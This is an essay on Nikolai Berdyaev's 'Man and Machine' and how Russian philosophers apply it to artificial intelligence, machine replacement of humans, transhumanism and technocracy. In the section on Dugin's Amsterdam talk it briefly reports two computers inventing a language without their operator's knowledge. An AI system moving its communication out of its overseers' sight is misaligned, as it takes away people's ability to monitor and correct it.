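# Nikolai Berdyaev in present-day Russian commentary on artificial intelligence

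## What Berdyaev argued in "Man and Machine"

Nikolai Berdyaev (1874–1948) was a Russian religious philosopher. He began as a Marxist, decided that Marxism could not answer the main questions about human nature, and became a Christian existentialist who put the freedom of the individual person before any system. The Soviet government expelled him in 1922, and he settled near Paris, where he lived until his death. His essay "Man and Machine" ("Chelovek i mashina") is about how technology affects human beings. Although artificial intelligence did not yet exist as a field when he died, Russian scholars, journalists and online writers now cite the essay when they discuss it.

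The essay appeared in May 1933 in *Put'* ("The Path"), a journal of Russian religious thought that Berdyaev founded in 1925 and edited until it closed in 1940. Walker Trimble made a new translation for its ninetieth anniversary, Berdyaev (2023), *Man and Machine*. In the accompanying commentary, *Reading Nikolai Berdyaev’s ‘Man and Machine’*, Trimble (2023) calls the essay popular philosophy that engages mainly with the books then on Berdyaev's desk as editor. One of these was Oswald Spengler's *Der Mensch und die Technik* (1931), in which the master of the world inevitably becomes the slave of the machine. Berdyaev agrees that the machine enslaves people but denies that this is inevitable. According to *Berdiaev et la technique*, the French critics known as "non-conformists", who attacked the assembly line along with capitalism and America, clearly followed his lead.

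### Means and ends

Berdyaev starts with the Christians of his day, who he thinks have not yet understood technology as a problem. Most consider it religiously neutral, a matter for engineers, while a minority sees in it the triumph of the Antichrist. He finds both attitudes lazy, since the majority does not notice the problem and the minority is only frightened.

Berdyaev defines technology very broadly. The Russian word *tekhnika* covers both machines and technique, and he uses it for any method of getting the greatest result for the least effort. His examples include industry and war, but also the technique of writing verse or practising law, and yoga, which he counts as a spiritual technique. Technology in this sense is always a means, while the ends of life belong to the spirit. The danger is that people become so occupied with the means that they lose sight of the ends altogether. He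 sees a symptom of this in the popular definition of the human being as *homo faber*, the tool-maker. He thinks Marx's view of history has the same fault. Nobody can think or pray without an economy to live on, but it does not follow that the economy is the purpose of life. Berdyaev makes an exception for scientists making discoveries and engineers making inventions, for whom technology can become the main content of life and still belong to the life of the spirit.

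Berdyaev borrows a distinction from the French followers of Thomas Aquinas between *agir*, the free exercise of one's powers, and *faire*, the making of products. The emphasis is on the person acting in *agir* and on the thing produced in *faire*. He argues that "the thing is set above the person" in the technical age, because the aim is to make as many products as possible with as little effort as possible.

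This leads to what Berdyaev calls a basic paradox: culture cannot exist without technology, yet the final victory of technology would destroy culture. He explains it by dividing history into three stages. In the natural-organic stage, the spirit is still immersed in nature. In the cultural stage, it separates from nature and forms its own sphere, although people of culture still keep gardens and horses and look at the clouds. In the technical-mechanical stage, the spirit sets out to master nature. These stages are types as well as periods. *Социология и метафизика техники Н.А. Бердяева* (Malinkin, 2024), an article by a Moscow sociologist for the 150th anniversary of Berdyaev's birth, compares them to ideal types whose real examples exist side by side. On this reading, the technical stage may never completely replace the other two, but it relentlessly crowds them.

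### Organism and organisation

The rest of the essay depends on a distinction between an organism and an organisation. An organism is born and can itself give birth. It is whole from the start, and its purpose lies within it. An organisation, in Berdyaev's sense, is something people put together from parts for a purpose of their own. A clock behaves very purposefully, but the purpose belongs to whoever made it and wound it. But he adds that a mechanism also has an inertia of its own, which can act back on the organiser and even enslave him.

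Berdyaev describes the technical age as the passage from organic to organised life. Ancient Greeks and medieval Christians saw nature as an eternal order to which human life had to conform. He thinks technology damaged this belief more deeply than the theory of evolution did, because evolution changes things within nature, whereas with machines people face a reality they made themselves.

Berdyaev writes that "the creation revolts against its creator", and compares this to the Fall, in which humans rebelled against God. His first example is that rationalising industrial production causes unemployment, which in 1933 he calls the greatest disaster of the time. He accepts machines doing human work, which ought to end poverty and slavery, but complains that a rational process has had irrational results. In a short imagined dialogue, the human tells the machine that he needs it to make his life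 easier and himself stronger, and the machine answers that it has no need of him and he may as well disappear. For Berdyaev, the extreme case is the factory system of the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who broke manual work down into timed movements, because it turns the worker into an improved machine.

Berdyaev draws on the Christian teaching that God made humans in his own image and likeness. The machine, he writes, wants humans to accept its image and likeness instead, but a human being cannot do so without ceasing to exist. He argues that organisation requires an organiser, who must be an organism. On Berdyaev's own definitions, a mechanised organiser would have no purposes except those somebody else had given it. He concludes that the spirit which created the machine will always keep an irrational remainder that no technique can absorb. But he also thinks that organisation tends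 to mechanise the organiser, and he expects a "titanic struggle" over this.

The person (*lichnost'*), the central concept of Berdyaev's philosophy, is at stake in that struggle. Trimble translates the term as "individual" but warns in a note that the English word is hollow compared with the Russian. For Berdyaev, a person is a unity that sets its own goal and will not serve as a part or instrument of anything else. He therefore sees the person as the opposite of a machine in every respect, while a mechanised society seeks to use people as parts and instruments.

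### The new cosmos

Berdyaev argues that machines are a new category of being, distinct from both organisms and inorganic nature. He draws on Jacques Lafitte, a French civil engineer who published *Réflexions sur la science des machines* in 1932. Lafitte held that organised bodies exist alongside inorganic and organic ones and form a "kingdom of machines". Machines consist of inorganic materials and obey physical laws, but inorganic nature contains no machines. They exist only in society, and they appear after human beings and through them.

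Works of art, such as Hamlet or a Beethoven symphony, are also new realities that have their own existence and affect people's lives. But art is symbolic and reflects a world of ideas, whereas technology, Berdyaev says, reflects nothing and simply adds to what exists. Through technology "a new cosmos is created", and the human being becomes a "cosmiurge", a maker of worlds.

Berdyaev also uses the word "cosmos" more literally. Technology ends what he calls the telluric period of history, when people felt the earth beneath them as deep, sacred and maternal. Someone who can fly into the stratosphere feels it as a planet moving through infinite space. Copernicus had already established this in theory, and the silence of those spaces had frightened Pascal, but technology lets people experience it. Along with the fear, it gives them a sense of power, because they now seem able to master the space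 in which they felt lost.

Later talk of the machine as a cosmic force goes back to these pages, where the force comes from human beings. Lafitte thought that machines form an evolutionary series closely comparable to that of living things, but Trimble points out that Berdyaev instead regards the technical as a mode of human activity, "natural but not inevitable". For Berdyaev, the new cosmos shows both the terrible power of human beings and their penchant for slavery. Malinkin quotes the émigré philosopher Ivan Ilyin, who as early as 1933 called the idea of the machine as a third form of material being brilliant and credited it to Berdyaev, mentioning Lafitte only as someone with related ideas.

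### The holders of secrets and the world without people

Berdyaev worries about who will have power on this scale, and he is thinking mainly of war. The new weapons, unlike the old cannons and sabres, can destroy large cities and threaten the existence of culture. He warns that a small group of people with technical secrets will be able to hold all of humanity hostage. "Hostage" is Trimble's word. The Polish translation that Ewa Matuszczyk made from the text in *Put'*, Bierdiajew (1995), *Człowiek i maszyna*, has the group holding all humanity in its power "like a tyrant". Berdyaev says the French writer Ernest Renan had already foreseen this. He proposes no law or institution against it. He argues that once such power exists, everything depends on the spiritual and moral state of those who use it, and the question of technology becomes a religious one.

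Later descriptions of Berdyaev as a critic of technocracy draw on this warning. The word "technocracy" does not occur in the English text of the essay, though Trimble uses it in his commentary. The passage fits one meaning of the term, rule by those who command technology, but fits the other, rule by technical criteria of efficiency, much less well. The second meaning better fits Berdyaev's remarks on Taylor and the rationalisation of life, where he names no ruling group.

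The most famous passage comes a page later. Berdyaev describes a "terrible utopia" that he says sometimes "comes to the surface", in which perfect machines run everything at maximum efficiency. The last people have turned into machines and then vanished, because breathing and the circulation of the blood had become useless. Factories still produce, aeroplanes still fly, and the radio carries music and the speeches of the dead. Nature is wholly subdued. Berdyaev calls this "non-existence in technical perfection".

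Some later quotations of this passage leave out how Berdyaev frames it. He introduces the scene as a vision that sometimes comes to people, and immediately after describing it he says that the outcome depends on the strength of the human spirit. He then says that people must not give technology full autonomy and must subordinate it, like everything else, to spiritual values. He thinks the human spirit will be equal to this task only if it unites with God. A secular reader can accept the warning without accepting the remedy, but for Berdyaev they belong together.

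### Against going back

Berdyaev does not oppose machines. He understands why John Ruskin and Leo Tolstoy revolted against technical civilisation, but he considers their revolt powerless because nobody carries it through. People refuse to fly but take the train, dislike the Métro but happily ride the tram, or love silent films but cannot bear the talkies. They are only defending an older technology. The past they long for never existed, he argues, because memory has removed its evils. He cites the poem "The Village", in which Pushkin describes the charm of a Russian country estate and then suddenly recalls that the estate depends on serfs. For Berdyaev, life before the machine relied on the terrible exploitation of people and animals, and machines can help free them from it. He predicts that the present age will also end, when technology is subordinated to the spirit, but he does not expect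 people to give up machines.

Berdyaev thinks the machine mainly endangers the soul, by which he means emotional life, rather than the spirit. Trimble's translation mistakenly has him "fear" that the machine is a fundamental danger to the spirit. In the Russian sentence, which Malinkin quotes, he writes "I do not think" that the danger is chiefly to the spirit. The Polish version agrees with the Russian, and so does the rest of the paragraph, even in Trimble's English. The heart "can scarcely bear the touch of cold metal", Berdyaev writes, and in Proust and Gide he finds only intellect and sensation where the heart used to be. The spirit is the free and active power in a human being, and technology may rouse it by demanding more of it. He even thinks the machine age improves religion, because it weakens inherited habit and leaves a more personal faith. But he also thinks modern life moves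 so fast that each moment exists only for the sake of the next and people have no time for eternity.

Much of Berdyaev's hope depends on the claim that pressure will strengthen the spirit, and this claim is the weakest point of the essay. Malinkin compares it to Nietzsche's saying that what does not kill me makes me stronger. He replies that the threat may provoke spiritual resistance, but it may also provoke none, or provoke it only in a few people. Ninety years later, he sees it only in a few. Berdyaev says only that the spirit may prove strong enough.

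His model of the right attitude is Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), the eccentric Orthodox thinker who founded what became known as Russian cosmism. In *Philosophy of the Common Cause*, Fedorov called on humanity to unite to defeat death and literally bring all the dead back to life, using science and technology as well as Christian love. As Trimble explains, the resurrected generations would need other planets to live on and bodies made of new materials, which is why many now regard Fedorov as a forerunner of transhumanism, the movement to surpass human nature by technical means. Berdyaev admires him for combining great faith in technology with hatred for the spirit of machine civilisation. He also admires Fedorov's reading of the biblical prophecies of the end as conditional warnings of what will happen if people fail to act. Berdyaev treats his own terrible utopia in the same way.

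Near the end, Berdyaev answers those who say that the machine cripples human beings. "The machine is not responsible for anything", he writes, and blaming it is beneath human dignity. He argues that dehumanization is a state of the human spirit and that the rule of the machine is only its projection. In his account, capitalism brought that rule about, and Soviet communism took it over and made a religion of it, though the same technology could also help to build a more just society. This seems to conflict with the earlier pages, where he describes a machine that talks back and wants to remake people in its likeness. The two could be reconciled if the earlier language is a figure of speech for the inertia he attributes to all mechanisms, but Berdyaev does not reconcile them himself, and readers who know only half of the essay can form very different views of him depending on which half they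 know.

### Return to Russian readers

The essay was soon translated in the West. French, German, Croatian and Dutch versions appeared by 1935, and Countess Olga Bennigsen's English translation was published in London in *The bourgeois mind and other essays* (1934). The essay did not appear in the Soviet Union until 1989, when the Moscow journal *Voprosy filosofii* ("Questions of Philosophy") printed it in its second issue of the year. Malinkin cites the 1994 reprint, in a two-volume collection of Berdyaev's writings on creativity, culture and art.

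Conferences and lectures in Moscow, St Petersburg and Kraków marked the 150th anniversary of Berdyaev's birth in 2024. Moscow State University lists them in a booklet on his legacy, *Наследие Н.А. Бердяева в современной учебной программе и научных исследованиях*, along with topics for a student seminar. The topics include freedom, evil, war and the meaning of history, but neither they nor the event titles mention technology. Malinkin, also writing for the anniversary, chose "Man and Machine" because he considered technology the most topical subject in Berdyaev's work.

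## Scholars who read Berdyaev as foretelling the replacement of humans

I. A. Ivanyushkin published *Искусственный интеллект* ("Artificial Intelligence") in the philosophy journal of Moscow City University in 2019. The article uses Berdyaev's "Man and Machine" to argue that AI will replace human beings, and combines Berdyaev's ideas with those of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and the contemporary Russian thinker Alexander Dugin. It grew out of a talk Ivanyushkin gave in May 2018 at a Moscow conference in memory of Boris Yudin, a philosopher of science and bioethicist. Yudin often returned to *Cybernetics* by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who predicted that the modern industrial revolution would devalue the human brain.

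Ivanyushkin starts with the dispute over whether machines can think. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine might pass for a person in written conversation, and researchers came to treat this as a test of thinking. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that any physical system that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for intelligent action. By 1980 John Searle had answered with his "Chinese room", in which someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules well enough to pass as a speaker. Searle concluded that a machine could likewise pass any test without understanding anything. Ivanyushkin sees no agreement since then on what would make a machine intelligent.

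He thinks programmers have stopped waiting for an answer. According to an encyclopedia entry he cites, researchers in the 1980s and 1990s still tried to make their models more like humans by adding emotions, beliefs and practical skills. By 2019 they no longer needed the human brain as a pattern. Machines were already reading and interpreting each other's data, which he takes as a sign of a kind of existence that never was and never will be human.

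### Different levels of being

Ivanyushkin mainly argues that no machine will ever have spirit, or what psychologists would call consciousness. He writes that spirit and machine are "different levels of being" and credits existentialist philosophy with having shown this. He also argues on religious grounds that God created human beings, human beings created the machine, and no AI can reverse that order. He adds that people can live without machines, or could until recently, but a machine cannot start without people.

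If he is right, even a perfect AI would be a non-human thing in the human's place, not a copy of a human being. Its program would wholly determine it, and it would have no creative freedom. Ivanyushkin takes from Vernor Vinge's science-fiction novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* the idea that a machine could know everything without being aware of itself, because automation does not need awareness to work well. The loss would therefore be just as great even if a machine could do everything people do, and do it better.

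Ivanyushkin criticizes transhumanists, who expect technical additions to the body and mind to give them power over life. He argues that they owe their freedom to remake themselves to humanism, the tradition they are rushing to disown. In his view, giving up their humanity would be their last free act, a "creative suicide", because whatever came afterwards would run on an algorithm. He regards the union of human and machine as a passing stage, after which only machines would remain.

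Ivanyushkin holds that machines would gain nothing from replacing people, because will and value belong to human beings. Without people, there would be nothing for which a machine's power could be good or bad. He compares a perfect AI without people to a patient with delusions of grandeur who feels an excess of strength but lacks the will to use it. He also uses the image of a crushed Pepsi can on an asteroid, from the 1985 film *Enemy Mine*. He concludes that a machine has a little being only as long as people are alive to give it some.

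Much of this depends on the first claim, which Ivanyushkin describes as a firm conviction. Searle's argument does not prove that claim. At most, it shows that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding, so a machine built on another principle might still understand. The argument from creation will persuade only readers who already believe that spirit comes from God and that people cannot pass it on to what they make. Someone who thinks a machine could be conscious will also reject the conclusion about value, because a conscious machine could care about its own existence. Ivanyushkin also does not consider animals, which might still suffer and enjoy things in a world without people.

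Ivanyushkin's objection to transhumanism is strong against a plan to replace people with programs but much weaker against an implant or a longer life. A person who uses freedom to change the body does not give up that freedom unless the change produces something unfree. Ivanyushkin does not explain why the union of human and machine must eliminate the human.

Ivanyushkin argues that machines can displace humans without having a will, because people are doing it for them. He follows Ernst Kapp, a nineteenth-century German philosopher who held that humans create their tools spontaneously, without fully understanding what they are doing. Millions of programmers and ordinary users build the Internet in this way, and nobody directs them. In his view, the programmers do not reflect but earn money, compete to write clever code and blindly believe that this is how things should be. He offers no evidence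 for this, and he himself praises Wiener, who helped to found the field, for making the danger clear to society.

### Heidegger and Dugin's Amsterdam talk

Ivanyushkin finds the same thought in Heidegger's "The Question Concerning Technology", which he dates to 1954, about twenty years after Berdyaev's essay. Heidegger calls the essence of modern technology *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing". It is a way of encountering the world in which everything appears as a stock of resources to be ordered and used. Ivanyushkin stresses that *Gestell* has a source beyond this world, like one of Plato's ideas, and that people using technology reveal something hidden in being. He calls the two philosophers close in spirit but does not suggest that one influenced the other.

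Ivanyushkin and Berdyaev are less close on responsibility. Ivanyushkin leaves open whether machine existence comes from human freedom or from the human spirit's dependence on outside forces. Berdyaev insisted that the machine is not to blame for anything and put the responsibility on human beings.

The article cites Dugin as proof that these ideas are still current. He is a political philosopher who draws on Eurasianism, a Russian tradition that sets Russia apart from the West, and on the German "revolutionary" conservatives. He has written four books on Heidegger. In *Alexander Dugin's Heideggerianism*, Millerman (2018) argues that Heidegger is central to Dugin's political theory and that even its apparently unphilosophical concepts have a Heideggerian meaning for Dugin.

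On 7 April 2018 Dugin spoke in Amsterdam on "The Advent of Robot", at a festival of economics and philosophy where Peter Sloterdijk and Slavoj Žižek also appeared. Ivanyushkin reproduces much of the talk in his own free translation. Dugin begins by calling the city virtual compared with the village, because it has neither winter nor spring and is always light. He says city life has prepared people to become robots, and they are nearly halfway there. If robots replace them, in his view, this will only continue a process that Heidegger described as metaphysical, a "melody" that goes on for ever. Dugin mentions a driverless Tesla that killed a person, and two computers that invented a language without their operator's knowledge. But he also says that people once chose this path, and he asks why nobody wonders whether the choice was right.

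Dugin takes his answer to what a robot is from Heidegger's *Being and Time*. Heidegger uses *Dasein* for the kind of being that humans have, for whom their own existence is an issue, and *das Man* ("the they") for the anonymous way of living in which people do and think whatever one does and thinks. Dugin identifies the robot with *das Man*, then says that it has no *Dasein* at all. This is awkward, because for Heidegger *das Man* is one of the ways in which *Dasein* exists, so a thing without *Dasein* could not strictly be *das Man*. Dugin repeated the idea in January 2019, when he wrote that people create AI by abolishing *Dasein*.

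In the passages Ivanyushkin translates, Dugin names Heidegger but never Berdyaev. Ivanyushkin himself makes the connection, commenting after the remarks on city and village that Dugin is in essence repeating Berdyaev's formula about the passage "from organic life to organised life". He quotes the formula accurately, and the resemblance is real but limited. Dugin wants to go back to the beginning of the melody, whereas Berdyaev thought a return to the old rural order impossible and distrusted the people who idealised it.

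Ivanyushkin criticizes parts of the talk, noting that Dugin first seems to bless the replacement of humanity as part of an eternal process and then calls the process a human decision. The first attitude reminds him of Hegel, because it accepts the end of humanity as long as the absolute spirit goes on developing in the machine. He objects by asking who will be left to hear the melody. He still counts Dugin as a defender of human beings against transhumanism, and he most likes Dugin's warning that it will be too late to start thinking once robots run our lives.

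In a later text on AI and colonialism, Dugin describes AI as a product of Western thinking that subjects other societies to Western meanings and goals. He dismisses the Russian chatbot GigaChat as a clone of ChatGPT with extra restrictions "to please the authorities", and argues that Russians cannot build their own AI until they are clear about their civilisational identity. This is difficult to reconcile with the Amsterdam talk, because if every robot lacks *Dasein*, a Russian one would too.

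### Two quotations

Ivanyushkin cites an online copy of the 1989 Moscow reprint of "Man and Machine". Besides the formula about organised life, he quotes the essay twice, and both times the context changes the meaning.

Ivanyushkin introduces the first quotation by complaining that transhumanists and cognitive scientists are deaf to it. It says that technology multiplies the good things of life but does not touch a Christian's conscience, and that it "poses no spiritual problem". Berdyaev did write these sentences, on the first page of the essay, but they describe the majority view among Christians, which he rejects in the same paragraph. He later says that the question of technology "inevitably becomes a spiritual question". Ivanyushkin mistakes the majority view for Berdyaev's own, which is easy to do because Berdyaev names the people who hold it once and then states it for several sentences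 as if he agreed.

Even if Berdyaev had held the view, it would not support Ivanyushkin's conclusion that people should not expect a machine to solve their spiritual problems, because whether a machine poses problems does not determine whether it can solve them.

In the second quotation, Berdyaev says that a time is coming when there will be perfect machines "but there will be no more human beings". Ivanyushkin says that Berdyaev is speaking directly about the future of humanity here. Berdyaev's warning looks like a prophecy because Ivanyushkin leaves out the preceding sentence, which contains the words "terrible utopia", and uses an ellipsis in place of a clause saying that people could have ruled the world with these machines.

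One of Ivanyushkin's own footnotes suggests the right reading. In it, he writes that the Russian edition of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* opens with lines from Berdyaev's *The New Middle Ages* (1924), and he explains them as an appeal to prefer a free human being in an imperfect world to any beautiful utopia. If Berdyaev was making that appeal, he described utopia in order to prevent it.

### What is left of the argument

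The claim about spirit can no longer rest on that quotation, but other passages of Berdyaev's essay support it better. He describes the reality that technology creates as "not spiritual and not psychical" but "superphysical", which is close to Ivanyushkin's different levels of being. He also says that the spirit which made the machine can never become wholly mechanical, and he calls the machine "inherently anti-humanistic", almost the same word that Ivanyushkin uses of AI. Berdyaev did not ask in so many words whether a machine could be conscious, and these passages do not prove that it never could. But a reader who shares his view of spirit has good reason to expect that it could not.

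Near the end of the essay, in a passage Ivanyushkin does not quote, Berdyaev warns that putting the machine's image in place of God's would exterminate the person and substitute "a different, non-human existence" rather than create a new person. This being would start out human and would not notice at first that it had stopped being so. In the utopia too, the last people turn into machines before they vanish. Berdyaev's warning therefore supports the case against transhumanism better than the case against AI as such, since he describes people changing themselves into something else and does not mention a separate artificial mind displacing them. Even against transhumanism his support is limited, because he admired Fedorov, who wanted to overcome death with the help of science.

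Mamychev and Mordovtseva, in *Идея технологического будущего в контексте смысла и конца истории Н.А. Бердяева*, also concentrate on how technology changes people. They relate Berdyaev's ideas about the end of history to robotisation and digitalisation, and argue that technology leads to a new type of society and human being. But they also think he brings readers back to the role of human beings in history. Pavlov (2025), in *Полюс активности и полюс пассивности в экзистенциальной рефлексии о технике в русской философии*, goes further and reads him as calling on people to act.

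Ivanyushkin writes that for Berdyaev technology puts an end to everything human, including humanism and love. Berdyaev does say that technology deals humanism "terrible blows", but he expects the technological age to end with technology under the control of the spirit. Ivanyushkin can still believe that machines will inevitably replace people, but he cannot cite Berdyaev as having foretold it.

He does not hold that belief consistently. In one place he says that humanity will end somehow, and that it makes little difference to the last person whether a superintelligent machine, a nuclear war or a pandemic causes it, because the soul is immortal. Elsewhere he urges people to meet new technology with good will and sober judgement informed by culture and religion. He wants writers and film-makers to show the public what life with AI could be like, exaggerating where necessary, and he recommends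 the film *I, Robot*, in which rules meant to protect people end up enslaving them. Berdyaev's utopia, with its opening sentence restored, is a picture of this kind.

Ivanyushkin thought there was still time for this, because the AI systems of 2019 had "very narrow" areas of use. That reason no longer holds, because a single general-purpose model can now write software, work on mathematics and hold a conversation. His claim about spirit is unaffected, since it never depended on what machines could do.

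## Scholars who read Berdyaev as a call to take charge of technology

Several scholars read Berdyaev as demanding that people take responsibility for machines, whereas Ivanyushkin read him as forecasting that machines would replace people. Pavlov, a philosopher at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, makes the clearest case. He places Berdyaev at the "pole of activity" in Russian thought about technology because Berdyaev wants people to direct technology as its subjects rather than be its objects.

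Pavlov bases this reading on the rest of Berdyaev's philosophy. Berdyaev objected all his life to a kind of Christianity that crushes people under their own sinfulness and presents God as an outside power threatening them with eternal torment. He called this "transcendentism", and he also saw it where people let nature or society crush them. In his metaphysics the spirit is free by right but lives as a captive in the natural and social world. A person whom technology uses as a tool is captive in the same way, and the spirit frees itself by taking back control of technology and accepting responsibility for it. This does not license a will to power, because Berdyaev thought that atheistic programmes of liberation could easily turn into a new tyranny, and he expected a free spirit to limit itself by true values and its tie to God.

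Berdyaev's idea of a new cosmos fits this reading well. In his account, people could no longer rely on an ordered universe after Copernicus, so they looked to the subject, the "I", for support. Now that they can act on the whole planet, they no longer need the earth's protection. Berdyaev treats this turn to the subject as something closer to growing up. Pavlov notes that Heidegger also traced technology to the modern habit of putting the subject at the centre, but judged that habit entirely bad.

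### Bibikhin and the "imperialism of man"

Pavlov puts Vladimir Bibikhin, the philosopher who translated Heidegger's *Being and Time* into Russian, at the opposite pole. In the essay "Philosophy and Technology" (1987), Bibikhin attacks the "imperialism of man", by which he means the technical domination of nature. He blames it on an attitude he calls plunder, which means tearing a thing out of its surroundings in order to know it. He thinks neither technology nor scientific thinking has to work this way. In his reading, Leonardo da Vinci felt the planet as his own body and designed his inventions out of that experience, so that technology became a way of caring for the world, but European science then followed the path of plunder.

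Bibikhin does not think people can get back by making an effort. In his lectures he describes a helplessness, *amekhania*, that people cannot bring about themselves. It happens to them, as thinking does, and the final subject of such thinking is the world itself. According to a 2024 talk by A. V. Mikhailovsky that Pavlov cites, the young Bibikhin's views were close to Berdyaev's, but he changed his mind after his job required him to summarise Heidegger's late works.

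Pavlov concludes that the two philosophers are less opposed than they seem. Both criticize people's alienation from the world and want to make their relation to it whole again. They explain the alienation differently. Berdyaev thinks the spirit is captive in the world and must free itself, while Bibikhin thinks the world is good and people should return to it.

Berdyaev and Bibikhin share some common ground, but it does not settle what to do about a particular machine. Berdyaev would try to direct it to a better purpose, while Bibikhin would suspect that the wish to direct things is part of the trouble. Pavlov himself observes that Bibikhin condemns mechanism outright, while Berdyaev seems to think organisation can serve good ends. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since Berdyaev also valued contemplation and found something creative in it.

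Pavlov discusses AI only briefly, in the article's introduction. He cites the American technology writer Kevin Kelly, who argues in *The Inevitable* that as AI takes over human occupations, it pushes people towards questions it cannot answer. One is what a human being is if the ability to reason no longer distinguishes people from machines. Pavlov adds that the spread of AI raises new problems for ethics, but he does not return to the subject. Kelly's question would have troubled Berdyaev less than it would most philosophers, because Berdyaev defined the person by the freedom to set ends, not by reasoning.

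### Idols and the order of values

Malinkin also thinks that everything depends on people, but he has much less confidence in them. He complains that Russia and all the other industrial countries ignored Berdyaev's lessons and made no adequate political decisions based on them.

Malinkin presents Berdyaev's argument as an account of idolatry. People need to believe in some higher power, and when they stop believing in God they give technology the worth that belongs to God alone. They built machines to escape heavy labour and have more room for spiritual growth, but they came to love the machines for their own sake and to serve them. Berdyaev believed that God had given the world an eternal order of values, with the ends of life above its means, and that people had reversed it. He thought capitalism had made matters much worse but was not the root cause, and Malinkin reads it as itself a result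 of what people had come to want. Restoring the order of values would therefore limit the power of the machine.

The American philosopher of technology Carl Mitcham (2023), in *Berdyaev Returns*, gives a similar reading without mentioning AI. Berdyaev accepts technical civilisation as a fact and asks what it means for religion. Christianity once freed people from the gods and spirits they saw in nature, and Mitcham takes him to imply that it could free them from their enchantment with machines in the same way. Mitcham had included the essay in a 1972 anthology, when the only English translation omitted a long passage on Fedorov. Readers of that translation missed Berdyaev's main example of a Christian who wanted to use technology.

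Malinkin uses Berdyaev's "new reality" to mean both a period of history and a new kind of being. The new kind of being includes machines and the people whose minds and social life technology has reshaped. He compares the new reality with the "noosphere" of the Russian scientist Vladimir Vernadsky, who regarded humanity as a geological force. In this comparison too, the cosmic power belongs to human beings.

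Malinkin touches on technocracy without discussing it directly. Berdyaev's *tekhnika* is broad enough to include methods of organising society, now called social technologies, and Malinkin adds in a footnote that democracy without its ideology is only a set of such methods for running a state. Berdyaev's answer was what he called personalist socialism, in which the person is the highest value and people organise society rather than being organised by it. The state could enforce justice, but brotherhood would have to be voluntary. Malinkin contrasts this with the German sociologist Max Weber, who also saw no practical alternative to the rationalisation of life but left each individual to struggle with it alone.

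Malinkin mentions AI only in his conclusion, in two lists. In the first, he names AI, deepfakes and genetic technologies as sources of difficult moral problems. In the second, he cites AI, cloning, sex change and brain chips as evidence that Berdyaev's nightmare is coming true. He says machines are growing more like people, displacing them and gaining power over them, while people take on the image and likeness of the machine.

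Ivanyushkin could have written this. But Malinkin immediately adds that the final authority in all these matters is the values of those who make the decisions, from governments and businesses to private individuals. If so, the outcome is still open, and the nightmare is at most a tendency. The second list is also a poor guide to the nightmare, because Malinkin does not explain how cloning or a change of sex would turn people into machines.

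### Technocratic faith and the end of history

Mamychev, a political scientist and lawyer, and Mordovtseva, a scholar of culture, say considerably more about AI. They use "technocratic" to describe a state of mind, not rule by engineers or by standards of efficiency. They take the idea from the German writer Friedrich Georg Jünger, who said that technocrats are dogmatists because of their faith in their knowledge, not because of the knowledge itself. Such people are sure that machines will solve every problem humanity meets. Mamychev and Mordovtseva think that today's generations share this "technocratic consciousness", however much they quarrel, and that Berdyaev sensed it coming.

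They also update his account of how technology displaces nature, arguing that a second artificial environment is now displacing culture, which was the first. Young people get much of their experience, including their emotional experience, through digital intermediaries. GPT-type chatbots and other AI systems imitate teaching, upbringing and leisure. Berdyaev wrote of a longing for the lost paradise of nature, and on this account people are now losing a "sociocultural paradise" as well. Given what he said about people who idealise the past, he would probably have distrusted the phrase.

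Mamychev and Mordovtseva's best argument is that AI systems learn from material produced by a particular society, so they absorb its prejudices and then apply them when they make expert judgements or regulate people's affairs. This contradicts the technocratic myth that algorithms are impartial and will free people from discrimination and the power of elites. Mamychev and Mordovtseva give no example, and the argument owes little to Berdyaev. It does agree with his view that the machine is not to blame, because the prejudice comes from people, and it shows how rule by supposedly neutral technical criteria can hide somebody's preferences.

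These scholars are less careful with Berdyaev's images. In one exchange, the machine tells the human that he may as well disappear. They read this as a premonition of the threat from robots and write that the "terrible utopia" has in essence become reality. They quote the passage in full, including the sentence that calls it a nightmare people sometimes have. But in the nightmare there are no people left, and that has not happened.

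The idea of the end of history in their title comes mainly from Berdyaev's earlier book *The Meaning of History* (1923), which argues that time is a kind of evil, because the future devours the past and the present is only a vanishing point between them. Berdyaev therefore rejects the belief in progress, which promises paradise at some moment in time, whereas history can be fulfilled only in eternity. Mamychev and Mordovtseva apply this to technology. They describe technical progress as the latest attempt to regain paradise without God, and say it hurries humanity towards the end. There the "old man", the human being as the Fall left him, dies, and the world is transfigured rather than destroyed. They see the break with the earth and the move into an infinite cosmos as part of the same transition.

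It is hard to draw a policy from their article. The abstract calls for a humane basis for digital change, which would overcome the catastrophic course of technology and turn history into a triumph of human reason. But by the end they write that the faint religious optimism of "Man and Machine" gives way to a view of history whose end is inevitable and tragic. Berdyaev was more hopeful than that, but he would not have put his hope in human reason alone.

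### Trimble against Harari

Trimble, who translated the essay, brings Berdyaev into the argument about AI more directly. He wrote his article in English, from Berlin, and published it in a St Petersburg journal. He finished it in the spring of 2023, when people were still astonished by ChatGPT. In it he criticises the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had just argued in *The Economist* that AI had hacked the operating system of human civilisation. Harari called AI an "alien intelligence" that people had encountered on earth and knew little about.

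Trimble replies that this makes AI sound like a meteorite, when it is "something that we have made, designed, financed, and sold". He traces the mistake to Harari's book *Sapiens*, which treats tools and humans as equal agents in history and claims that wheat domesticated people. This lets Harari present a cosmic encounter between two equal opponents and ask what to do about it without first asking "who is doing this and why?" He therefore misses the political and financial interests involved. Trimble still calls Harari's proposals for government regulation reasonable.

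Berdyaev partly supports this, since he too traced the machine back to people, but he was less interested in identifying who was to blame. He comes closest to addressing who is responsible when he warns about the few who will hold technical secrets, but Trimble does not use that warning here.

Trimble's second complaint is that Harari cannot say why human culture deserves defending against machine culture. If humanity is one species among others, with a useful set of features, then a machine with better features has as good a claim to be defended. For Berdyaev, character and will make a person unique, so losing to a machine at chess or seeing it compose music takes nothing essential away. Trimble therefore considers the current anxiety misplaced. He fears instead "that we choose to imitate our machines before they choose to eliminate us". He suggests that if a chatbot's sentences are indistinguishable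 from ours, perhaps we repeat ourselves too much.

To support this, Trimble quotes Berdyaev's utopia. In his version, a time will come when there are perfect machines "but there will be no humans at their helm". The Russian doesn't mention a helm; it says that the human being will be no more. Trimble's version describes people giving up control rather than ceasing to exist. That is closer to his own worry than to Berdyaev's sentence, although the people in the utopia do turn into machines first.

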